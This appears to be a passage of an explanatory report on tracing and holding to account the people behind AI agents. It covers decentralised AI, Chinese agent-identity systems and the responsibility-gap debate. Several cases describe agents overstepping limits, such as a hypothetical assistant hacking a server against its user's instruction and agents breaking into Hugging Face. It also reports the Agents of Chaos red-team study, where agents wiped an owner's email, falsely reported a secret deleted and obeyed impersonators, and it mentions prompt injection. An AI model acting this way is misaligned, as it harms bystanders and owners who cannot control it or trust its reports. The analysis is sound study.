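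Their framework is more useful for noticing that people can benefit from being hard to hold to account. The operator chose to rotate between AI companies. Whatever the motive, this left each company with only part of the record.

### Six places where control can disappear

MJ Rathbun had an operator who could switch it off. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) considers systems that may have nobody who can do that. In decentralised AI, many parties share the work of building or running a system, often using a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. The paper divides such systems into six layers.

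| Layer | When someone is in control | When control has dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A company keeps them on its own servers | Anyone can download, alter and pass on copies |
| Training | One company trains the model | Strangers train it together over the internet |
| Computing power | A cloud company rents out its machines | An open market matches anonymous buyers and sellers |
| Harness: the instructions, tools and memory around the model | The provider sets them | Users rewrite them, or the agent does |
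| Identity | The provider has checked who the customer is | No one can trace the agent to a person |
| Ownership | One person or company can stop the agent | The agent holds its own money and nobody can override it |

A system can cause trouble without being fully decentralised at any layer, because partial decentralisation at several layers adds up. MJ Rathbun is a mild example. Its models came from ordinary companies, but its harness was open-source software that it could partly rewrite, and its accounts did not identify anyone. One person still controlled it at the ownership layer, so Shambaugh's request to shut it down could work once the operator appeared.

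Hu and Rong distinguish two ways governance can fail. In an *accountability gap*, no one can identify a principal to address. In an *incapacitation gap*, the principal may be known but cannot alter or stop the running system. Either gap prevents what they call normative address, which means communicating rules to someone who can understand and follow them. For six days, no one could identify MJ Rathbun's principal, although that principal could still alter or stop the agent.

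### Agents with offspring

Their main example of missing principals is Spore.fun, a blockchain system in which AI agents reproduce. Each agent issues its own token and pays for its own computing power. When the token's total market value passes a threshold, the agent produces offspring with random changes, such as to how often they post or how their instructions are worded. No human decides to create a particular agent, and its funding is hard to cut off because it earns its own money.

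Suppose a tenth-generation agent publishes an attack like the one on Shambaugh. Hu and Rong say that such systems have no human principal to address, which is true in the sense that nobody asked the agent to act on their behalf. But somebody wrote the rule that lets successful agents reproduce, and somebody launched the first ones. People who buy an agent's tokens may also help it reach the threshold.

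The victim can therefore ask the designers why they released agents that multiply without supervision. Whether the designers must also answer for this attack depends on how far they could have foreseen it. If they could not have foreseen it, and none of the buyers knew what they were encouraging, the attack may have no author, even though the design has one. It would then be a stronger example of an authorless action than anything in the matplotlib or OpenAI cases.

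### Prison for the founder, business as usual for the code

The incapacitation gap is easier to see in a case without AI. Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that makes it hard to tell where cryptocurrency came from. A court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison, but the service kept running. Hu and Rong use the case to show that punishing a person may have no effect on code that nobody can switch off.

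This is a failure of control more than of accountability. The court identified Pertsev, judged his conduct and imposed a severe penalty, which is all that Bovens's definition requires. Unlike a driver who has gone abroad, Pertsev could be made to answer, but he couldn't stop the service. Releasing something that even its makers can't stop is also a choice, and people can demand a justification for it.

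The distinction matters most to future victims. Someone whose stolen money passed through Tornado Cash might be glad to see a founder questioned in court, but that doesn't protect the next victim unless the service itself changes.

### Rules that nobody has to obey

Hu and Rong conclude that governance of decentralised AI has to move from policy to protocol, meaning the technical rules built into the infrastructure that agents use. A speed limit works by telling drivers what to do and punishing those who ignore it, while a device that caps a car's speed works whoever is driving. The hall's website could have required the bride to confirm any cancellation of her reservation. The booking helper could not then have cancelled it without her, and nobody would have needed to identify the helper or explain the rule to it.

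Hu and Rong accept that such rules need governing too. They demand good conduct from the people who build the infrastructure rather than from the agents, and they set four conditions: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. People affected by the rules should be able to see and challenge them, and the builders should not hold arbitrary power over everyone else. For Hu and Rong, the central political problem is finding a democratic way to authorise these technical choices.

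Contestability still requires someone who can consider a challenge and change the rule. On an ordinary website, that is the company that runs the site. An open market for computing power may have no such company, and an agent restricted elsewhere can move there. Hu and Rong's remedy is therefore hardest to apply where control is most dispersed.

Making a rule impossible to alter would stop agents and their operators from removing it, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting it. Tornado Cash already has rules built into its infrastructure, and no court can change them. Even the hall's simple safeguard could leave the bride unable to cancel her own reservation if she lost access to her email account, and she would then need to reach a person with the authority to cancel it for her.

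## Can every action by an AI agent be traced to a person?

In the RubyGems and matplotlib cases, finding the people behind the agents depended on stray clues and on an operator who chose to come forward. Governments, companies and researchers now want to make tracing routine by giving agents identifiers to present when they act. This can work for registered agents if they use services that check registrations and keep a record, but other agents remain as hard to trace as before.

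### One payment, two links

Suppose Li runs a small catering business in China and has an AI agent order her supplies. The agent buys fish from a wholesaler for 3,000 yuan but enters the wrong account number, so the wholesaler takes the money from a restaurant that ordered nothing. Chen, who owns the restaurant, wants his money back and to know who took it.

Chen needs to link the payment to Li's agent, and then the agent to Li. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate links, from action to agent and from agent to principal, which a legal proceeding has to join. The paper uses "principal" for whoever bears legal responsibility for an agent, and assumes that this person also runs it. Li fits this description. In the case of the cancelled wedding reservation, the principal would probably be the events company and not its customer.

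Chen needs both links to trace the payment to a person. If he knows only which agent made the payment, he has what Nissenbaum calls an opaque identifier, and he can't tell whose agent it is. Knowing only that Li has an agent that buys from this wholesaler doesn't show that Li's agent made the payment, because hundreds of other people may have such agents too.

The evidence for the links usually consists of signatures, logs and registry entries. Li's agent signs a payment instruction with a private key, a long number that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed even one digit of the instruction.

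| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the payment | Someone with the agent's private key approved exactly this instruction | Whether the agent, a helper or a thief used the key, and why |
| Wholesaler's log | The wholesaler recorded the instruction | Whether the record is accurate and complete |
| Registry entry | Someone registered this public key under Li's name | Whether Li still controls the agent, or ever did |

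If all three are sound, they lead Chen to Li, who can look through her agent's records and find the wrong digit.

### Identifiers and permissions

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an influential early proposal, Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving identifiers to instances of AI systems. An identifier for the model would not distinguish between the many instances that run on it. If each of the events company's four instances had carried its own identifier and the hall had recorded it, the hall could have told that the booking helper cancelled the booking. Arbel and colleagues count the proposal among those that could establish thin identity, the link to a human principal, but not thick identity.

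An identifier doesn't show that Li allowed the agent to spend her money. For that, He and colleagues point to work by Tobin South and colleagues (2025) on authenticated delegation. It adds credentials for the agent and a verifiable chain of delegation to OAuth and OpenID Connect, which people already use to log in to one website with an account from another, or to let an app read their calendar without giving it their password.

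With a scheme like this, Li could sign a permission for her agent to spend up to 5,000 yuan at the wholesaler before Friday. The agent could give a helper a smaller permission, perhaps 500 yuan for vegetables, and the wholesaler could check the chain back to Li before accepting an order. The mistaken payment of 3,000 yuan would have passed this check because it was within the limit. But if Li's permission had also specified which account to charge, the wholesaler would have refused the payment and Chen would have lost nothing.

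Other designs differ mainly in who learns Li's name. He et al. describe commercial platforms from companies such as Okta and Ping Identity that register every agent, tie it to a human or organisational sponsor and let the operator monitor what it does. "Know Your Agent" schemes also give agents public identities and track records, so that a wholesaler can decide whether to trust them. He et al. object that both kinds make accountability depend on revealing identity to businesses or the public.

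### No common standard

A wholesaler that deals with agents from many companies needs them to present credentials in a form it can check. In June 2026, an official of China's standards agency said there was still no international consensus on how to manage agents' identities, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) from SESEC, which reports on Chinese standards for European readers.

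Some groups are working on parts of the problem. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, includes an open framework for agent identity and authorisation in its scope, according to a W3C presentation (2024). The framework is meant to let agents from different organisations authenticate one another. The Agent Name Service, which He et al. mention, is a proposed directory of agents modelled on the system that turns web addresses into the locations of machines. It is an Internet-Draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which means it is a working document and not a standard.

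China has moved faster on a domestic standard. SESEC thinks China will very probably develop its agent protocols at home and then propose them to international bodies.

### Half the answer in each of two offices

He and colleagues describe a Chinese system that would let a court trace Li's agent without the wholesaler ever learning who Li is. They call the method split-knowledge binding, after a term in cryptography for dividing a secret so that no one holds all of it. It would work as follows:

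1. Li proves her identity to the Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police, using an app that checks her face. She does this only once.
2. The ministry confirms to the State Information Center, a body under the government's economic planning commission, that she is a real person. It also sends a reference number that stands for her. The ministry uses a different number for Li with every other service, so nobody can use the number to follow her from one service to another.
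3. Li installs the Center's software on her own computer and links her agent to it. The Center registers the agent's public key and issues a credential confirming that the agent has a verified principal, without naming her.
4. CNNIC, the national internet registry, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.
5. When the agent pays the wholesaler, it uses the credential to generate a new proof for that payment. The wholesaler checks the proof and keeps it.

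| Who | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler | Which agent made the payment | Who runs the agent |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, public key and current location online | Who runs the agent |
| State Information Center | Which agents belong to which reference number | Whose number it is |
| Ministry of Public Security | Whose number it is | Which agents belong to it |

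Only the reference number links the two halves. To trace the payment, a legal authority takes the agent's identifier from the wholesaler's records and orders the Center to hand over the matching reference number. It then orders the ministry to provide the name that goes with that number. The legal authority sees both halves, but neither the Center nor the ministry does, even during the trace.

The separation offers some protection. The Center's database lists agents and the ministry's lists names, so a thief who copied only one would not get both, as they would from a single combined database.

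Protecting Li's privacy means that Chen cannot find out for himself who took his money and has to get the authorities to start a trace. To justify this, He and colleagues argue that any method that let victims unmask agents would also help companies spy on their customers. That is a reasonable defence for large losses, but the authorities may not bother with a trace for 3,000 yuan.

### Would a bad reputation be enough?

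He and his colleagues consider three ways to control agents without tracing them to people: making their behaviour visible, giving them public reputations and preventing harmful actions in advance. They think all three are useful but none is enough for fraud, injury or breach of contract. You can watch everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. A bad reputation may warn the next wholesaler, but it doesn't return Chen's money, and no preventive system catches everything. They conclude that only a reliable path to a definite legal person "carries legal force".

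This is persuasive about lawsuits but too strong about redress. Just as the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays some victims of untraced drivers, the wholesaler could require a deposit of 5,000 yuan from any agent without a known principal and repay Chen from it, even if no one found Li. However, the deposit would not cover a much larger loss or show how the mistake happened.

The split design also makes reputation less useful, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If the wholesaler bans Li's agent, she can register another, and the wholesaler won't know that the same person runs both. As a partial remedy, the Center can revoke credentials by reference number. Any service that checks credentials would then turn away all of Li's agents the next time they tried to act, without learning her name.

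That is considerable power over someone who may depend on her agents to run her business. The Center's procedures allow only authorised government agencies to request a block, though nothing technical stops the Center from acting alone. He and his colleagues say it is still unsettled which agencies qualify and how someone like Li could appeal.

### What China has put in force

He and his colleagues described a system that had not yet opened. They had tested it internally and planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it opened on schedule. The first author runs a company that helped develop the system and owns shares in the venture that operates it, and the others work for public bodies that run it or verify organisations for it. Their paper contains no data on how well tracing works, and they say no law requires anyone to register an agent with the system.

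Several other Chinese measures deal with the identity of agents:

- **May 2026:** Three government bodies issue guidelines on the development and use of AI agents, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).
- **June 2026:** The standards agency announces seven technical documents on connecting agents, including one on identity codes and one on identity management. SESEC explains that these are guidance, but that the agency plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after trials.
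- **July 2026:** Agents in key industries receive more than 2,000 identity codes at a conference in Beijing, according to Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*.
- **October 2026:** A research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, opens a separate identity network for agents to applicants. Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* describes it as a trial.
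- **November 2026:** The industry ministry issues a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with agents installed. Agents used on these devices should carry a unique identity code, according to the text in ITHome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*.
- **March 2027:** Rules on "distributed digital identity", which lets people manage their own credentials using a blockchain, come into force. Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027* reports that they encourage the use of such identities for AI agents. Registration is voluntary, as ITHome's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》，2027 年 3 月 1 日起施行* (2026) makes clear.

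By December 2026, China had guidance, trials and a notice about devices, but none of them required every agent to have a traceable principal. The notice comes closest, but a code that distinguishes the agent on Li's phone from every other agent does not by itself connect that agent to Li. The notice also does not cover an agent she runs on a rented server.

China's digital plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for more standards on agent identifiers. The plan does not yet specify how agents will prove who they are or that they have authority to act for someone, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

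### The right key in the wrong hands

Even a complete trace can lead to the wrong person. If a thief copies the private key of Li's agent and uses it to buy fish, the signature is valid and the registry entry is correct, so the trace ends at Li. According to He and colleagues, nobody can pin an action on an innocent person whose agent's key never signed it. This doesn't help Li, because her agent's key did sign the purchase. Their system includes precautions against hijacking while she is linking the agent, but their analysis doesn't cover later theft of keys from her own computer.

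An attacker may not need to steal an agent's key to misuse the agent. Suppose a rival caterer hides an instruction in a web page that Li's agent reads, and the agent obeys it and orders 200 lobsters. The agent signs the order with its own key, though the rival is most to blame. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls such inputs prompt injections and cites developers' figures for models released up to July 2025, which show that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. To find the rival, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read, which a signed order doesn't record.

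Helper agents cause a milder problem. In the Chinese system, helpers that connect through the same software as the agent that started them also share its key. If Li's agent starts three helpers and one of them enters the wrong account number, the trace leads to Li but doesn't show which of the four agents did it. That is enough for Chen to get his money back, but Li needs to know which helper it was to question it or correct its instructions. Separate keys would solve this, though she would have to register each helper, including those that run for only a few minutes.

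### A student with a hundred agents

Suppose a fraudster pays a student 500 yuan to pass the face check and then links a hundred agents to the student's identity. If one of the agents steals from Chen, the trace works as intended and leads to the student, who may have no money and no idea what the agents were doing. In their proposal, He and colleagues assume that people will sell verified identities in this way, as they have under every system that requires real names. Their design makes this cheaper for the fraudster, because the student has to pass the check only once, however many agents the fraudster adds.

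They conclude that a trace may identify a definite principal who is not responsible. A number plate may likewise identify a keeper who is not responsible. If registered principals had a duty like the British keeper's duty to name the driver, the student would have a reason to reveal who had paid for the face check. Such a duty would achieve less if the fraudster had recruited the student through an anonymous account or stolen the student's identity.

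The algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose has the same weakness, because its certificate would lead to a disclosed owner who might also be standing in for someone else.

### Agents that nobody registered

A fraudster can also avoid registration. Many capable models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. As Bengio and colleagues explain, people can use and modify these models without oversight from the developer. The fraudster could run one on a private computer, give it no credential and send it to websites that don't ask for one. Decentralised agents with no single operator may have nobody to register them.

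Some developers add hidden statistical marks to their models' output, but these may not be enough to trace such an agent to a person. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can remove or forge the marks fairly easily. Even a reliable mark might identify only the model, which thousands of people could have downloaded.

Registration therefore depends largely on the businesses and public bodies that agents want to deal with. If banks, wholesalers and booking sites all refuse agents without credentials, an unregistered agent can't do much business. But it can still cause harm wherever nobody checks, as on the hall's website. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough.

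A trace can also stop at a border. If Chen's restaurant were in Lisbon, he would need a Portuguese authority to obtain Li's name from two Chinese agencies. Countries have no agreements with each other on recognising agents' identities, according to He and colleagues. They predict that countries with strong protections against government abuse will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that trade between agents will fragment as a result.

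### Who keeps the records?

Logs are least useful when the party under suspicion holds the only copy. After the attack on RubyGems, outsiders suspected OpenAI's agents, but they couldn't search the company's logs, which were the natural place to look for confirmation.

The Chinese design improves on this because the service that an agent deals with keeps the proof of each transaction. Li can't hide the payment by deleting her own records, and the wholesaler can't forge a payment from her agent without the agent's key. But the wholesaler could still delete a genuine proof, for example to hide that it had ignored a warning about the account number. It would be safer if both sides kept signed copies, so that neither could remove the evidence on its own.

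The same problem arises when officials misuse the tracing system. The Center may log which reference number it handed over, and the ministry may log which number it turned into a name. No outside body can currently combine the two logs to check whether a trace was proper, because it would then have both halves of the secret. No one notifies Li of a trace, either. If officials looked up her name without good reason, they would control the evidence of their misconduct, and she would not know to ask for it.

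He and colleagues suggest regular reviews of who may order traces, published statistics, and an independent oversight body that could demand both logs. The system they described included none of these.

### A blog about the fish market

Suppose Li also uses her agent to publish an anonymous blog about poor hygiene at the fish market. If the blog's host requires a proof for each post, it learns that a verified person is responsible but not who that person is. This protects Li from the market traders and from the host, which has no name to sell or leak.

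Li is less safe if the host and the wholesaler compare records. Both see the same agent identifier, so they can work out that the blogger buys fish for a small catering business, which may be the only one in the area. He and colleagues concede that no identity system can prevent this kind of inference, because an agent's behaviour can reveal whom it works for. Li could set up the blog's agent separately so that the two businesses see different identifiers, but the State Information Center would still know that the same unnamed person ran both agents.

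The system protects her least if local officials own the market. They might persuade a legal authority to order a trace, and both agencies belong to the same state. He and his colleagues say that nothing technical would stop an improper trace. They also warn of "function creep", in which a government gradually extends a power built for serious crimes to minor ones. Just knowing that someone could find her name is enough to put a would-be whistleblower off writing.

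They compare their design with two alternatives. With a user-held identity, as in the European Union's planned digital wallet, Li would decide what to reveal each time. This selective disclosure can be very precise. For example, China's new distributed identities would let you prove that you are an adult without giving your date of birth, according to unwire.hk's *內地數碼身份新規 2027 年 3 月 1 日施行 港澳居民可憑回鄉證申請* (2026). But if Li can choose to reveal nothing, Chen can't rely on her disclosure to get his money back.

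The other alternative uses cryptography to require several institutions to cooperate. For example, five institutions could each hold part of a key, and a trace would need any three of them. Two corrupt institutions could not then identify Li, even under orders. He and colleagues admit that this protects against abuse better than their own design, but they object that it would be hard to manage for a whole country and that the state would probably appoint all five institutions anyway. The second objection is serious only if the same officials can put pressure on all five, so it is a reason to include institutions that those officials don't control.

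For He and colleagues, the choice depends mainly on whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. They favour leaving the identity with the state if companies are the greater danger, and with the user if the state is. They say no country should use their design unless its courts can credibly restrain the authorities that order traces. They decline to judge whether China meets this condition, which is what Li most needs to know before she publishes anything.

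### Every action or only some?

The loss of privacy also depends on how many actions are recorded. He and colleagues call the set of actions that produce a retained, verified record the "accountability surface". A service could require a proof once per connection, request or message. More frequent proofs tie more actions to an agent, but they also show the service more of what the agent does.

Suppose Li's agent reads 180 web pages, sends 15 messages and places five orders in one morning. If every service demanded a proof for every action, there would be 200 records of her morning, most of them about her interests. If only actions with legal effect needed a proof, there might be records of just the five orders, including Chen's mistaken payment. The argument for tracing made by He and colleagues concerns only actions with legal consequences, so they favour something like the second approach.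 In their system, each service decides whether to demand a proof.

However, it isn't always obvious beforehand which actions will have legal consequences. The hall might have demanded a proof for payments but not for cancellations, even though the cancellation did the damage. A better rule would demand a proof for any action that can take away another person's money, booking or access, even if the agent makes no payment and signs no contract.

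This rule would still miss some harms, such as the Medicare portal breach, in which OpenAI's agent took nothing away from anyone. Requiring a proof for every request might have led the Australian government to OpenAI sooner once it noticed the breach. But it would also have given the government a record of everything that people's agents looked up on the portal, which seems too great a loss of privacy for the sake of catching an occasional intruder.

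Publishing is harder to classify than reading, because a post can expose a dirty fish market or smear a volunteer programmer. If agents could publish without a proof, Li's blog would be safer, but Scott Shambaugh would have had no better way to find out who ran MJ Rathbun. A website could reduce this conflict by forwarding complaints to an agent's operator without revealing the operator's name. The operator could ignore the complaints, but Shambaugh could have sent his questions to the operator on the first day instead of waiting six days for that person to come forward.

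## Does finding the actor settle who is responsible?

Even when a complaint reaches the right person, they may truthfully say that they neither ordered nor expected the harm. MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and a student who sells a fraudster a verified identity may know nothing about what the fraudster's agents later do.

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through a hypothetical case in which everyone involved is easy to find. It reports the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community whom IMDA brought together.

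Alice has a personal-assistant agent, sold by Company Y, that can operate a web browser much as a person would. She lets it read a document, hosted by cloud company Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. Whenever she gives the agent a new task, she tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One day, she tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At midnight, Z's service is down for maintenance and the agent can't read the document, so it hacks into Z's servers. The attack keeps Z offline for longer and exposes other people's documents, and criminals use the leaked data to steal some of those people's identities.

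The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the hack as a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Z could probably trace the attack to Alice quickly, since the agent was looking for her document. But Alice had told the agent to ask first. Company Y never wanted its product to attack anyone, and the developer of the underlying model had never heard of Alice or Z.

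### The responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody who meets these conditions. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) recounts, manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but they cannot foresee everything an autonomous machine will do. Matthias thought society would have to either ban such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which no one is responsible for what they do. The argument has four steps:

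1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could control and foresee it.
2. The makers and users of some autonomous machines can neither control nor foresee everything those machines do.
3. The machines can't be responsible either, because they are not fit subjects for blame or punishment.
4. So when a machine does harm that nobody could control or foresee, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007 and treated the gap as a reason not to build them. If the argument applies to Alice's agent, the attack on Z is authorless, even though Z can find everyone involved.

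Whether finding the actor settles who is responsible depends on how precisely people must be able to foresee a harm. IMDA distinguishes foreseeing that an agent might do some harm, foreseeing the type of harm, and foreseeing how it would come about. Suppose a company's trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent might cause financial losses. Negligence law generally requires only that people could have foreseen the type of harm, so the company could still be liable.

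Members of the Singapore group disagreed about how far this goes. One could argue that hacking a server is an abnormal escalation from booking a class. Some members replied that everyone knows agents act unexpectedly, so everyone who builds or uses one has foreseen unexpected harm. That makes foresight too easy to establish, because people can't work out which precaution to take from a warning that anything might happen.

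But what people can foresee also changes with experience. The group met between March and May 2026. By the autumn, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI as attributing this to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". After that, a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable that an agent might hack a system to get past an obstacle.

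### Is there really a gap?

In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) sort the philosophers who have responded to Matthias into those who think the gap is unavoidable, those who try to close it, those who deny that it is a serious problem, and those who distinguish several kinds of gap.

Daniel Tigard denies the problem in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. For instance, people might come to expect anyone who sells agents to explain what those agents do. That would help later victims more than it would help Z, which was attacked before anyone had settled what to expect.

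Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke report that Peter Königs thinks it is unclear when responsibility gaps occur and why they would matter morally. This is partly convincing. Z could get its money back without anyone being morally responsible, much as the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates some victims of untraced drivers. But people whose identities were stolen may also want to know why a stranger's assistant was able to attack Z, and they won't learn that from being compensated.

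*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage". On its account, a system either has the full capacity to govern itself by norms or lacks it, and systems built to optimise something lack it. An agent therefore can't take over any of people's responsibility. Designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking its work. But just as a storm's damage isn't always someone's responsibility, ruling out the agent doesn't show that any person had enough control and foresight to be responsible.

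*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and proposes two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Alice's case seems to involve problems with both knowledge and control, since nobody can be sure what led the agent to attack Z, and the person it was working for was in no position to stop it.

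*Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that the debate repeats an older one about the importance of the reactive attitudes Strawson described, such as resentment and indignation. That would help explain why the debate has lasted so long. If responsibility is mainly about deserving resentment, the attack on Z may well leave a gap, because nobody seems to deserve much. But Z has several people to ask if responsibility is mainly about owing an explanation.

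### Lending an agent your freedom

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think the user should answer for what the machine does. In their view, people have a right to act freely only if they recognise the same right in others and accept blame or punishment when they violate it. Machines can't do this, so they have no such right. A user who gives a machine a goal to pursue lends it the user's own right, which comes with a duty to respect other people's. Since the user takes on this responsibility before the machine acts, no responsibility gap can arise afterwards.

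This works well for someone who uses a risky machine for a risky job, but it is hard on Alice, who took more care than many users would and whose agent disregarded her instruction. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke hope that making users responsible would indirectly push companies to build safer machines, but Alice can't easily compare how well companies train their agents to obey.

They reject a rival proposal that people who use a machine knowing something could go wrong accept responsibility for whatever does. They object that travellers who know about muggers are not responsible for being mugged. But the travellers are the victims, whereas Alice's agent put other people at risk. A closer comparison is someone who takes a large dog to a playground. If the dog snaps a sturdy lead and bites a child, most people would expect the owner to answer for it, but they would blame the owner less if the dog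 had always been gentle.

### An accident without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can owe an answer even when they have done nothing wrong. The main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the child's parents. They are entitled to ask him what happened, what precautions he took, and whether he takes their loss seriously.

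Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable in this way for a harm if:

- they caused it or contributed to it; and
- they had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

Neither condition requires fault. The lorry driver can say that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control, which may be his only answer. That answer protects him from blame, but under strict liability in law, evidence of care doesn't affect whether someone has to pay.

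Kiener builds on John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when people fail to do what it requires. If you should have taken your children to the beach today and didn't, you have a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. After the accident, the driver has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering the parents. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes and doesn't claim to have proved it. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. Someone who agrees with Shoemaker could still think the driver ought to talk to the parents.

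If Kiener is right, there are fewer actions that nobody has to answer for. The driver who parked the car with the undetectable brake flaw contributed to the damage when it rolled away, and drivers must guard against such damage. The driver would owe the other car's owner a short answer but deserve no blame.

Alice, Company Y and the model's developer would likewise all owe Z an answer. Kiener therefore thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility. With a self-driving car, the engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users may all have contributed to a crash. Holding all of them answerable is impractical, but picking out only a few is arbitrary and unjust. Leibo and colleagues similarly worry that responsibility for AI agents could become so diffuse that it has little effect.

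This dilemma is less serious for explanations than for punishments, because Z can ask Alice, Company Y and the developer to reply without doing any of them an injustice. Kiener also accepts that it may be appropriate to approach people with more responsibility first, which gives Z a reason to start with one of them. Someone could also volunteer, as Company Y would if it announced that it will deal with every complaint about its agents. For Kiener, others could then hold it answerable without treating it unjustly.

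Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 for a form of vicarious responsibility, meaning responsibility for what someone or something else does. He held that computing professionals are morally entangled with the systems they create and should take responsibility for the harm those systems do, even when the professionals are not at fault. This suggests that Company Y and the developer should take responsibility for Z, whereas Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would assign it to Alice.

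### Who could have stopped the attack?

The Singapore group started from what each party controlled. Who should answer also depends on who could foresee the outcome, who benefits and who is able to put things right, and these aren't all the same party.

| Party | Control | Foresight | Benefit | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, the user | The task and the instruction to ask first | A general warning that the agent might act unexpectedly | A place in the class | Her agent's access to the document |
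| Company Y, which built and supplied the agent | The agent's tools, permissions and approval steps | Could test whether it ignores instructions or breaks the law | Sales of the agent | The agent, for all its users |
| The model's developer | Training and general safeguards | Could test for a tendency to hack, but knew nothing about Alice's task | Use of its model | The model, for every product that relies on it |
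| Z, the host | Its own security | Knew that attackers might target it | Business from hosting documents | Its servers, and warnings to people whose data leaked |

Alice could have watched the agent all night, but then she might as well have booked the class herself. IMDA suggests judging her by what a reasonable non-technical user would do, and her instruction to ask first probably meets that standard. If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, a stronger instruction would not have helped, because the agent understood her instruction and disregarded it. However, such reasoning does not always reflect what led to an action.

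Company Y seems best placed to answer. An agent can weigh a written instruction against the risk of losing a place in the class, but it can't simply reason its way past a technical lock. Y could perhaps have locked the agent out of accounts and servers until Alice pressed a button. It can explain why it didn't, and it can add such a lock for every customer. Its explanation might still be good if it had tested the agent thoroughly and found no practical lock for an assistant that has to use the whole web.

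Even so, Z could lose a negligence case against Company Y. Z would first have to show that Y owed it a duty of care, which requires a close enough relationship between them. They are strangers, and a duty to protect anyone whose servers an agent might attack would be close to a duty to the whole world. Z would also have to prove what caused the attack, which might be the training, Y's design or Alice's wording, and the companies might be reluctant to disclose their code.

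The model's developer can make hacking less likely in many products at once, and it can warn companies such as Y about the remaining risk. The company that made the browser tool has less to explain because the tool worked correctly, though perhaps it could have blocked some dangerous websites.

Z is a victim of the attack, but it also owes an answer to the people whose documents it was hosting. They can ask why its security, which met industry standards, did not keep out a personal assistant.

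The Singapore group considered a case in which everyone had taken reasonable care and the attack happened anyway. Under a fault-based system, Z and the victims of identity theft would then have to bear their own losses.

### An owner without email

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes real agents that acted against their owners' interests. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. They had email accounts, lasting memories and their own virtual computers, on which they could run commands. Their owners were supposed to be in charge.

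Natalie, a researcher, sent a made-up password to Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris. She asked Ash to keep the password secret and then to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When Natalie insisted, it offered to reset its entire email setup, asked her to confirm, and then reset it. Chris had to reinstall the software, which had taken a long time to set up. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email on the provider's website.

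Everyone involved was easy to identify here. Tracing Ash to its owner would have led to Chris, whose email setup Ash had wiped. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with Natalie, Ash, Chris, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model. They conclude that responsibility for such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

That is too pessimistic about this incident. Outside an experiment, anyone who talked someone else's agent into wiping its email would owe the owner an explanation. Chris could have restricted who gave Ash orders, but that doesn't excuse the person who talked Ash into it.

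Other agents were also too willing to help people who didn't own them. One refused to give a researcher a Social Security number from an email, but forwarded the whole email with the number in it. Ash gave someone else a list of 124 emails. In a test after the two weeks, Natalie impersonated Chris and told Ash that a fictitious man was threatening him. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts. If the man had been real, he could have traced the message to Ash and then to Chris, who had not written it or asked for it.

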